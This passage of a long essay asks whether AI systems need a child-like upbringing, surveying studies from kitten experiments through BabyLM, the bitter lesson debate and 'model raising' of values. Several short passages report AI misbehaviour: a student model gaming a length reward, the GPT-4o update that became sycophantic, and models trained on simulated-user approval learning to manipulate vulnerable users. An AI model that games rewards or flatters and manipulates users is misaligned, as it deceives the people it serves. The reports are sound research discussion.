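In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. For about three hours a day, each pair went into a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness attached to a bar. The other rode in a small gondola at the opposite end of the bar, and the gondola copied the first kitten's movements. Both kittens saw the stripes move in nearly the same way, but only the walking kitten caused the motion.

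The walkers learned to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, to blink at approaching objects and to avoid the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The passengers did not, but they caught up after about two days of moving freely in a lit room.

All three tests require a movement in response to a sight. As *Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out, the passengers may have seen exactly what the walkers saw but not learned which movements went with it. A later team repeated the experiment with some passengers that could control their motorised carts and others that sat still with something to watch. The team concluded that attention could take the place of self-produced movement, so walking may have helped partly by keeping the kittens interested.

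*Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether infants need a live tutor. Young infants can tell apart speech sounds from any language, but they get worse at foreign sounds between 6 and 12 months. Nine-month-old Americans attended twelve 25-minute sessions in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys. The speakers made eye contact and used the infants' names. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English.

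Afterwards, each infant heard one Mandarin consonant over and over. If the infant turned its head when the sound changed to a similar consonant, a toy started playing an instrument. Infants who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7%, compared with 56.7% for the control group and 50% for guessing. They did as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives.

Two other groups got the same speakers and materials on DVD, one as video and the other as sound alone. They did no better than the infants who had heard only English, although the recordings contained about 50% more syllables than the live sessions. They also paid less attention, averaging 2.8 out of 5 for video and 1.5 for sound alone, compared with 3.5 for the live tutor. Attention can't easily explain the whole difference, because the video group paid much more attention than the sound group but learned no more.

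The groups were small, with 10 to 15 infants finishing in each. A live person also differs from a recording in ways other than responding. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry and colleagues isolated the effect of responding by teaching two-year-olds new verbs over video chat. The children learned the verbs when the person on the screen was responding to them, but not when they watched a recording of that person's chat with another child. A machine experiment needs almost exactly this replay control.

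### Teaching a machine by approval

Researchers had meanwhile begun to study how ordinary people teach machines. In the mid-2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal at MIT built a simulated kitchen where an agent called Sophie had to learn to bake a cake. Eighteen volunteers trained Sophie by using a mouse to give rewards between −1 and 1. They could also attach a reward to an object, and were told that this gave feedback on what Sophie had just done with it.

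Many volunteers used these rewards to tell Sophie what to do next, for instance by rewarding the bowl before Sophie had touched it. An ordinary reinforcement learner misreads this kind of teaching because it treats every reward as feedback on past actions. The volunteers also gave more praise than punishment. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to point Sophie to an object, it learned faster and failed less often. When Sophie showed uncertainty by looking back and forth between objects, people got better at giving guidance when it was needed. Turing had argued that rewards carry too little information to teach with, and these volunteers seem to have run into the same problem.

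In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas, published a method called TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict its trainer's approval. The agent describes each possible act a in a situation s by a list of features, f(s, a). Its predicted approval H(s, a) is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight. When the trainer gives a signal h, the program updates the weights w:

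w ← w + α × (h − H(s, a)) × f(s, a)

Here α sets the step size. Suppose an agent is learning Tetris, and one feature counts the holes a move leaves. All the weights start at zero and α is 0.1. The agent makes a move that leaves two holes, and the trainer signals −1. The prediction was 0, so the error is −1, and the weight for holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The agent now predicts a signal of −0.2 for a move that leaves one hole and 0 for a move that leaves none. People take a moment to react, so TAMER can also spread each signal over the agent's last few actions.

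The agent then picks the act with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future rewards as other reinforcement learners do, because the trainer has presumably already thought about the consequences. By their third game of Tetris, TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while most programs that learned from the game's score had cleared almost none by that point. But after thousands of games, the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the TAMER agents ever did.

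TAMER also relies on the trainer judging the same act the same way every time. In 2017 James MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback depends on how well the learner is doing. People praise a dog for sitting until it sits reliably, and then they stop. A program that only predicts approval would then lower its rating of sitting, as if sitting had become a worse thing to do.

DeepMind later combined teaching with language in a simulated house full of toys. In its 2021 experiments, one person asked for something, such as moving a toy to another room, and another person controlled a body that tried to do it. The agent learned mostly by imitating recordings of such games, and it succeeded in 75% of its interactions with cooperative people. In 2022 the team had people watch recordings of the agent and mark moments when it got closer to its goal or further from it. From these marks,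 a second network learned to score each moment, using the rule

P(later moment is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(earlier score − later score))

The agent then practised with these scores as its reward, and people rated it higher in live interactions than the agent trained only by imitation. However, its teachers had marked recordings, and all its feedback during practice came from a network that predicted their marks.

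### A small writer and a larger editor

BabyLM's 2025 competition came closest to a controlled comparison for language. In its interaction track, a larger language model could teach a small one. The teacher's words counted towards the usual limit of 100 million words, and the student could write up to 100 million words of its own. The teacher could not reveal its weights or next-word probabilities, so it had to teach through text or scores.

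Charpentier and colleagues describe a baseline that the organisers built to learn from corrections. The organisers split the corpus into 20 parts and used one in each of 20 rounds. The student, a small GPT-2, received the first 256 tokens of a passage and wrote a continuation. The teacher, a Llama model with eight billion weights, then revised the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student trained on the corrected passages seven times, then trained on them twice more with a method that raises the probability of the teacher's version relative to the student's own.

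The winning entry, described by Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, used scores instead of corrections. A GPT-2 student first trained on ordinary text. It then wrote 331,200 stories, each continuing the same opening about a faraway land. The same kind of Llama teacher gave each story 0 to 3 points for readability, coherence and creativity. If S is the sum of the three scores and L is the length in tokens, up to 100, the reward was

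R = (S/9 + 0.4 × L/100) / 1.4

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A story with six points and 70 tokens earns about 0.68 before the penalty. A worthless story of full length still earns 0.29, and a student that had processed only 20 million words of text took this shortcut. Its stories got longer and the teacher's scores stayed near zero. The researchers found that a student needed somewhere between 20 and 50 million words of ordinary text before the scores could teach it anything. Turing would have started with rewards, but this student had to learn some language first.

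Mayer Martins and colleagues report that a million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of text. After this practice, a student that had processed 90 million words outscored one that had processed 500 million. But the scores came from the same teacher whose scores had been used to train the student, and they averaged only 2.3 out of 9. On BabyLM's tests, the most heavily pretrained student's score for tracking objects rose from 30.3% to 33.1% after practice, while most of its other scores changed little.

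The gain is still striking for so little feedback. The student was told only the sum of the three scores, which has ten possible values and so carries at most 3.3 bits. All the scores together come to about 140 kilobytes. The method reduces reading but increases computing, because the student wrote about 20 million words to earn those scores. This took 20 hours on one chip, about twice the computing needed for ordinary training on 900 million words.

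These are the average scores that Charpentier and colleagues report:

| Model | How it learned | Language tests | Human-likeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text only | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| Organisers' baseline | Corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| Winning entry | Scores | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| BLaLM | Text only | 54.4 | 23.6 | 39.0 |
| GPT-BERT | Text only | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

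The fairest comparison is between the first three models, which share a network design. The two with teachers did slightly worse on language than the one without, and somewhat better on human-likeness, which varies a great deal between models. GPT-BERT, whose network and training method are better suited to small amounts of text, beat all three by a wide margin. Choshen and colleagues report that no interactive entry outperformed those trained only on text. The organisers dropped the separate track for interactive entries in 2026, but entrants can still use a teacher in the main tracks.

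This result is better evidence about these particular lessons than about responsive teaching in general, because only four teams entered the track and neither the baseline nor the winner had a replay control.

### Conversation as a textbook

A fixed text can also contain conversations, from which a model might learn how people respond to one another. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on 10 million words of exchanges between children and the people around them. It scored 56% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, which is not far above guessing, while a baseline model scored 72%. It was better than the baseline at telling a child's real reply from a random one of the same length (64% to 58%).

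The team then tried to improve the model's conversation. Further training on pairs of real and random replies raised its score on that test to 68%. When another language model imitating a child wrote the good replies instead, the score barely changed. This comparison favored the real replies, because the test used the same kind of pairs.

The team tried four rewards, based on shared words with a teacher's reply, similarity of meaning, a quality score from 0 to 5, and the probability the teacher assigned to the student's reply. All four left the model slightly worse at recognising real replies. The reward for shared words also nearly halved the model's score on tracking objects, from 31% to 16%, while the other three raised it by a few points. None of this further training made a real difference to grammar.

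*CLASS-IT* (Capone, Bondielli and Lenci, 2025) reports similarly mixed results from fine-tuning small models on telephone conversations and on questions and answers about encyclopedia articles. The models improved slightly on tasks that involved more fine-tuning, but not consistently on tests of what they had already learned.

In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a teacher could improve a small model's conversation. Before any teaching, one model was asked what it liked to do in summer. It repeated the question and said that winter was about to begin. The teacher wrote better replies to fragments of telephone conversations, and the student was trained to prefer them to its own. The student's replies became more grammatical and held together better. But when people judged longer conversations, none of the four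 trained students passed for appropriateness or coherence. The teacher's side of the conversations also failed on both counts, so a weak partner may make a strong one perform worse.

In a second experiment, the teacher's language went from elementary to advanced over five rounds for one student, and from advanced to elementary for the other. The two students finished with nearly the same average on BabyLM's tests. This suggests that the level of the language mattered little, but the teacher followed a fixed schedule and didn't adjust to what the student could do, unlike a parent who simplifies a sentence because the child looks puzzled.

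### What the corpus taught first

Choshen and colleagues report that some BabyLM models produced hate speech, which also made it hard to keep an exchange going between student and teacher. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) found a likely source in the training text. Software flagged 3.12% of the sentences in the 2023 BabyLM corpus as toxic, compared with 0.95% in a reconstruction of the books and encyclopedia articles used to train BERT, Google's 2018 model. For hate speech, the rates were 0.55% and 0.34%.

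Much of the corpus, such as the film subtitles, was never meant for children. A child who repeats an insult from a film usually gets a reaction, whereas pretraining rewards a model for predicting the insult. Trhlik and colleagues found that a small model picked up social biases early in training, while its language was still improving. A teacher who starts after pretraining therefore has to correct bad habits as well as teach new skills.

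### Nothing to ask for

In the experiments with story scores and corrections, the student's words changed nothing except its own training, whereas a toddler who says "juice" may get juice. The student could not see or touch anything, and it had no wants. The teacher was itself a language model trained on trillions of words, so the comparison doesn't show what a child-sized amount of experience could achieve without bulk training. Each team usually relied on a single teacher, so its student may have picked up that model's style rather than learned to converse.

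Some researchers have tried rewards closer to the feedback a child gets. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned baseline that would learn from caregivers' reactions. A network trained on real family conversations would predict whether an adult would respond to the student model's sentence in a way that signals a problem, such as asking what it meant. The student would get a reward of 0 if the network predicted such a response and 1 if it didn't. Padovani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar reward led a model to produce fewer ungrammatical sentences but had little or no effect on its grammar test scores.

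Lennart Stöpler and colleagues ran an experiment that gave the student a reason to communicate. The student summarised a passage, and a second model had to answer a question using only the summary. If the answer was right, the student earned a reward. The reward changed how the student wrote but didn't improve its scores on language tests. Those tests mostly measure knowledge of grammar and facts, and a reward for being understood may improve something they don't measure.

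### Does human feedback count as social teaching?

Developers of large models already use human feedback in post-training, where a reward model learns which answers people prefer from comparisons they make. This method has a lot in common with TAMER. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

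Capone and colleagues count training with reward from human feedback among the things that language models and humans share, since both benefit from feedback on what they do. It meets part of the definition of responsive teaching, because the reward depends on what the model has just written, but it is closer to having homework marked than to being brought up. The people who compare answers usually don't follow one model over time or choose its next exercise. Many people's judgements are combined into one reward model, and most of the practice happens without them. The model has no way to get an explanation from them of what was wrong, and it receives no information about whether its answer was useful.

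### Learning from users

Users are more like a child's conversational partners, because they want something and react when they don't get it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on these reactions. In one method, if a user replied that an answer was too long, the model rewrote it to address the complaint and was then trained to prefer the new version. A second method chose between answers using a reward model that took account of the user's earlier conversations. Both methods made models better at following instructions and suiting individual users. However, the conversations were recordings, so the users who had complained never talked to the improved model.

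In 2025 the company Cursor used programmers' responses to train a model that suggests changes to their code. It released a version, recorded which suggestions programmers accepted, trained the model on the results and released the next version, sometimes several times a day. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model should stay silent when p is below a quarter. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. The model gets live feedback on a scale that no parent could match, but each response tells it only whether a programmer accepted a change to a few lines of code.

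Learning from approval is also risky when users enjoy being flattered. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally.

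## Does the bitter lesson rule out child-like design?

The bitter lesson rules out some child-like designs. It is Richard Sutton's claim that researchers who build human knowledge into AI systems eventually lose to those who rely on general methods and more computing power. If Sutton is right, designers shouldn't give a machine the concepts that psychologists attribute to newborns, or lead it through stages copied from child development. But the argument doesn't count against a machine that learns from its own experience. Sutton thinks AI needs more of that kind of learning, which is why he also criticises language models.

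### The argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, based the claim on 70 years of AI research. The argument has four premises:

1. Computing power gets exponentially cheaper, so much more of it becomes available in little more than the time a research project takes.
2. Building in what people know about a problem helps at first, but the gains level off and can hold back further progress.
3. Search and learning are general methods that keep improving as computing power grows.
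4. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, these general methods ended up ahead of programs built around human knowledge.

Sutton concludes that designers should build in ways of discovering knowledge and leave out the knowledge itself.

Suppose a researcher builds knowledge of chess into a program, which then plays as well as a general program with ten times the computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months at the same price, the general program catches up in 1.5 × log₂(10) years, or about five, even if its designers learn nothing more about chess.

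Go is the clearest of the four cases. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Chess is less clear. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second, but grandmasters had helped its engineers decide what makes a position good.

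Four victories are too few to establish the bitter lesson as a law. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it might not hold for the next 70 years.

### What is left of a childhood

Of all the parts of child-like design, inborn concepts conflict most clearly with the bitter lesson. Sutton wrote that the contents of minds, such as ideas about space and objects, are too complex to design by hand. He wanted researchers to "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". McCarthy had wanted nearly the opposite, a robot that starts out knowing about lasting three-dimensional objects. According to the Chinese site ScienceNet, Sutton described three-dimensional space and the laws of physics in a July 2026 talk as mere contents of the world we happen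 to live in. He thinks an agent should work them out by acting, as a baby does.

The same reasoning counts against stages that researchers plan by hand. When they unlock a robot's joints in an order taken from studies of infants, they build in a theory of how learning should proceed. This objection largely doesn't apply to an automatic curriculum, because an algorithm picks the tasks and can keep doing so as computing power grows.

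Giving a machine a child-shaped body also builds in guesses about which senses and movements matter. Sutton accepts bodies but doesn't require them. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that a machine could learn from experience as a robot, or operate entirely on the internet and learn to direct data traffic. He called animal learning "a source of inspiration but not constraint".

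Sutton is much more enthusiastic about curiosity. In July 2026 he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that a baby notices when it has nothing more to learn from a toy and moves on. He said the result would be transformative if an agent could measure its own learning like this and treat it as a reward. This is essentially the learning-progress reward that drove the robot dog in 2007. Sutton is also involved in a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, which aims to build robots tough enough to learn by trial and error for months instead of days. Such robots could test the suspicion that earlier infant robots stopped progressing because they ran for too short a time.

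### Brooks counts the human work

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had started the Cog project, replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that for most learning problems "a human is needed to design a specific network architecture". His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. It applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, because its designers knew that a cat looks the same in the corner as in the middle. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would enormously increase the computation needed.

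Brooks also thought that designers had built in too little. One network had classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. The network had not learned to recognise red this reliably, despite being trained on tens of millions of pictures. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a method uses, including the data, the electricity and the human ingenuity needed to make it work.

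Sutton has since said that the lesson allows sophisticated algorithms, as long as they improve with more computing power. This answers the complaint about ingenuity, but the example remains an objection, because the rule that an object looks the same wherever it appears is a symmetry of the visual world, and Sutton lists symmetries among the things not to build in.

A year later, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a network without most of this built-in knowledge. It cuts a picture into patches and has to learn how they relate to one another. After training on 1.3 million pictures, it did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but after training on up to 300 million, it matched or beat them. These results support Brooks's view for the smaller collection and Sutton's for the larger one.

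### When the data run out

Aw and colleagues centre their own reply to Sutton on this dependence on data. They write that "Scale suffices when data is abundant," but a child's experience is finite, and they think built-in structure is the right design in that case.

Their results on children's video support their view. On their short physics test, the Stanford network beat Meta's V-JEPA 2 by 58 points when both were trained on children's video, but by only 4 points when both were trained on large video collections. The second gap had little room to be larger because both networks scored close to perfect. Still, the pattern matches the Google experiment.

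Sutton's first premise is that computing power gets cheaper every year, but cheaper computing doesn't make a childhood longer. A researcher with 132 hours of one child's video can use a faster computer to go over it more times or train a bigger network, but not to get more of that child's experience. The bitter lesson is therefore a poor guide for anyone who wants to learn as much as possible from a fixed amount of data.

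### Evolution did some of the searching

Another reply is that evolution found an infant's inborn structure through search, by testing an enormous number of brains and keeping the ones that worked. Aw and colleagues suggest that structure found this way is a product of the bitter lesson and doesn't violate it.

It is hard to know how much built-in design the bitter lesson rules out. George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma and writes online as geohot, argued that engineers shouldn't write rules about traffic cones into a self-driving car, since human DNA contains nothing about them. But geohot (2024), in *where the bitter lesson ends*, then asked why it should be acceptable to hard-code what is in human DNA, when one could instead evolve a driver, or even evolve life.

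Copying evolution's results makes sense because repeating evolution is impractical, but nobody has a list of those results. McCarthy's list was an educated guess from psychology, and the Stanford researchers hand-coded the steps for finding an object. If a search process had found those steps, they would be a clear case of what Aw and colleagues describe. For now they are human knowledge that happens to work well, which Sutton expects more computing power to overtake.

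### Why Sutton criticises language models

Sutton only partly agrees with the many developers who cite the bitter lesson as a reason to train ever larger language models. He told Patel that these models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". In 2026 he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. Training on the internet improved them enormously, but the internet is finite, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

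His other objections concern what a model learns from. He thinks an intelligent system needs a goal, and that predicting the next token isn't one because it doesn't change the world. Patel suggested that a model is surprised when it predicts the wrong token, and learns from that. Sutton replied that the model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in response. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, so the model gets no feedback in ordinary use on whether it was right.

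A model's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. Sutton's "big world" hypothesis holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. An assistant has to learn its user's habits, just as a new employee has to learn what a particular client wants.

These objections apply more to pretraining than to the training that follows. When a model is trained on problems that a program can check, it has a goal and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Some companies also keep updating models based on how people use them, as Cursor did with programmers' responses. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, accepts Cursor as an example of continual learning, but complains that it pools the responses of many users, so no one can teach a personal copy something specific.

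David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton set out the alternative in a 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, describes this as a move beyond learning only from human data. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. They would act through more than text, and their rewards would come from measurable results, such as a user's sleep or exam marks, instead of people's opinions of an answer.

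Silver and Sutton also argue that imitation passes on human mistakes. A machine that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only experiments, which its training lacked, could have corrected it.

Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This shows how much an agent can add to what people give it. But AlphaProof also began with a pretrained language model, so it is an equally good example of bulk training followed by experience.

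### Sutton's own attempt

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton as calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient".

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network had already learned. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, which the network also learns, so that most weights would barely change when a new example arrives. He would combine this with continual backpropagation, which his group published in *Nature*. Ordinary training gives a network random weights only at the start, and their variety gradually runs out. Continual backpropagation keeps adding a few new units with random weights, which gives the network new variety to learn with.

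Javed says that these methods can't simply be applied to an existing model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. But he said on the podcast that "we can do as much pre-training as we want", as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton added that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". In 2025 Sutton had told Patel that language models were starting in the wrong place, so the disagreement now seems to be more about whether a machine keeps learning than about where it starts.

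### Karpathy's zebra

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, replied to Sutton's interview within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He agreed that language models aren't a pure case of the bitter lesson, since people write the text, choose the examples and tune the practice tasks. But he doubted that animals show how to do without this human input. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do so soon if it had to discover running by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already supplied most of the ability, and much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing.

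Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which learning by trial and error can work. The result is an imperfect replica of the people who wrote the text, more like a ghost than an animal.

Karpathy's own failure is the best evidence for this. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he recalls working at OpenAI on an agent meant to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started with almost no knowledge, pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting from a language model. The small story-writing student had the same problem and needed tens of millions of words before its teacher's scores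 could help.

Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning, while pretraining passes on knowledge. Comparing the size of the human genome with that of a language model supports his point. The genome has about three billion letters, or 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up about 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much. A genome is too small to store the strength of every connection in a brain, let alone encyclopedic knowledge.

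Karpathy largely accepted this. He thinks pretraining fills the network with facts and, separately, develops general abilities, such as picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. He would like to keep the abilities and remove many of the facts, because he suspects that models rely too much on memory. On this view, pretraining replaces both evolution and much of childhood and schooling.

The zebra is also an extreme case, since human babies take about a year to walk. But the kittens that rode in a gondola caught up within about two days of moving freely, which is more like adjusting a nearly complete ability than learning one from nothing.

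### What bulk-trained models could do by late 2026

By late 2026, models built by bulk training followed by reinforcement learning could solve problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve. One was the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, it holds that waves never stay extremely focused for long, so at a typical moment they are much less focused than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had proved it in every dimension.

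The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. People had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, the key step was a new auxiliary differential equation. One day after the model found the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

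The model had never crawled, handled a toy or gone through lessons in the order that a child does. This one case is enough to show that a machine doesn't need a childhood to do mathematics at the highest level. Turing's guess that education would in practice be essential was right only if training on most of the internet counts as education.

The proof also counts against Sutton's description of these models as mimics, since there was no existing proof for the model to copy. It is less of a problem for his main argument. A year earlier he had told Patel that mathematics is different because it is "more like standard planning", whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. A proof checker also provides the goal and reliable feedback he considers essential.

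His historical claim looks weaker. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge and then adding methods that scale "has always turned out to be bad". So far, systems that start from human text and then practise are far more capable overall than anything that has learned from scratch. This could still change. AlphaGo, which learned from human games, was the strongest Go program in the world for more than a year before AlphaGo Zero showed that those games were unnecessary. But Sutton would need a similar result in the world outside board games, and he said in July 2026 that his own design, OaK, couldn't be fully built yet.

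Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee the abilities of a small child either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed the first level of the coloured-grid test, and V-JEPA 2 did little better than chance at noticing impossible events. Karpathy calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence" (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, 2026). Neither failure shows that these abilities require a childhood, because a later model or a different kind of bulk training may well succeed.

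In a sense, the models also depended on human childhoods, because people who had grown up in the ordinary way wrote nearly all the text from which the models learned to reason. The models' mathematical record shows that a machine can use what many people learned growing up, but leaves open whether intelligence could have developed if nobody had ever had a childhood.

### Necessary or only efficient?

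Even if a machine doesn't need a childhood, having one could still be the better way to learn from little data, since a child needs only a tiny fraction of the words that a large language model trains on. But learning from experience doesn't make a machine data-efficient by itself. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but it played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. That is more than 130 times the 36,500 games a person would play at five a day for 20 years. Sutton argues for methods that improve with more computing power, and such methods can be extremely wasteful with experience. A child's advantage probably comes at least partly from what evolution supplied, as Karpathy and the Stanford team both suggest.

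Wasting data matters little when the data already exist, as most text does, but much more when a robot has to collect its own. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. A robot collecting one example per second would need about 475,000 years to gather that many, and a fleet of 10,000 would need nearly 48 years. Simulation can shorten this, and Sonya Huang, a co-host of the podcast with Sutton, pointed out that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulated worlds. Javed answered that teams of engineers have to correct those worlds whenever they differ from real roads. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

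A slow upbringing could also be worthwhile for a machine, because it would need to happen only once. Every human child has to learn to walk and talk from the beginning. But as Sutton told Patel, developers could raise one digital mind and use a copy of it as the starting point for the next.

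## Would a machine brought up kindly become kind?

If developers raised one digital mind and copied it, as Sutton suggests, every copy would start with the same character as well as the same skills. Patient teachers and good examples may not be enough to make that character kind. Children become kind partly because evolution gave them brains that respond to kindness, and a machine would need an equivalent from another source. Human text may supply part of that equivalent, but researchers disagree about whether that part would last. Tests of moral development have so far measured how models talk more than how they act.

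### Model raising

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) give the most developed current version of this hope in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They object that a language model learns its skills in pretraining and its values mostly afterwards, which they compare to "putting lipstick on a pig". Users can talk such a model out of its values, and even well-meant fine-tuning can damage them. The researchers would instead rewrite the pretraining text so that the model learns values together with knowledge. They call this model raising, and it has five elements.

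A single narrator, an "I" who persists throughout training, would present every text to the model. In the simplest case, a novel would begin with a line such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*." An ordinary pretrained model can imitate any of the people who wrote its training text. The researchers hope that using one narrator would give the new model a default character that has the values.

The narrator would also learn facts through lived experience. An ordinary corpus might contain the biography of a scientist who falsified data. In the rewritten corpus, the narrator reads that biography, "seeing how one lie required more lies", and thinks about the harm to the scientist's reputation and to public trust. The narrator would also take part in scripted conversations as a pupil, friend or grandchild. The material would run from simple to complex, for instance from definitions of honesty to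 historical cases of corruption and then to dilemmas in medicine and law. The text would reflect the chosen values from the first token.

Aydin and colleagues expect this to make a model's values much harder to separate from its knowledge and skills. They offer the proposal as an idea to consider and report no experiment.

A thin frame would probably do little. If the same ten words introduce every 1,000-word passage, then once the model has memorized them, nearly all of its remaining loss comes from the passage, just as before. The model still has to predict what Captain Ahab says, so it still learns to imitate him. It can learn to connect the narrator's values to the content only where the narrator reacts to it, because predicting the reaction requires working out what a decent person would think of, for example, a particular lie.

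Only another language model could write that many reactions. Aydin and colleagues suggest using a current model as the teacher, in a closed setting where nobody tries to corrupt it. The student would learn only from the teacher's text. They hope it would end up with the same values but hold them more firmly. The student could also pick up the teacher's mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that somebody has to choose the values, and that a raised model might not adapt easily to customers who want a different character.

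The idea of giving machines a moral upbringing is older than language models. In 2008, Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj presented a theory of ethical development in stages at a workshop of AGI-08, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or machines with abilities as broad as a person's. At the pre-ethical stage, a machine shows empathy only erratically. At the conventional stage, it understands the golden rule and its society's norms. A mature machine works out a coherent set of principles and extends its empathy to people unlike those it has known, and an enlightened one can question even its deepest beliefs. The theory linked each stage to a level of general reasoning, an approach that resembles Piaget's.

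A year earlier, Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, had suggested that a machine's experience should exemplify the principles it is meant to follow. Its teachers would therefore have to treat it ethically while teaching it ethics. But Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly machine.

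### Values that a program can check

Even if model raising worked, nobody could look inside the model and see what it had learned to value. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) proposed writing some of these values in a form that a computer can check. Each value has a property, such as "avoid deliberate lies", a priority, and a mark showing whether it is a strict rule. To choose between two actions, the program first rejects any that breaks a strict rule, provided an alternative exists. It then picks the action with fewer violations at the highest priority level where the two differ.

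Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth violates the protection of life, which has priority 100, while lying violates truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore lies, but it still records the lie as a violation. Nobody had to write a rule allowing lies that save a life. If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that it can't decide, and a teacher can turn the case into a new lesson.

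Drechsler and Plump want such checks to shape the whole upbringing by labelling training examples, choosing harder dilemmas and vetting actions. This brings model raising closer to the child machine with built-in logic that Turing sketched. But they trained no model, and their demonstration is a small program that receives each action with yes-or-no labels already attached, such as whether it endangers life. In real life, much of the difficulty is attaching the right labels, because an assistant that mistakes manipulation for friendly advice would pass every check.

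The strict order also causes trouble because one violation at priority 90 outweighs any number of lower-priority violations. Because an action either endangers life or doesn't, a one-in-a-million risk of death must count either for nothing or for as much as near-certain death. Drechsler and Plump accept that a practical version may need thresholds and a way to handle uncertainty.

### The detached lever

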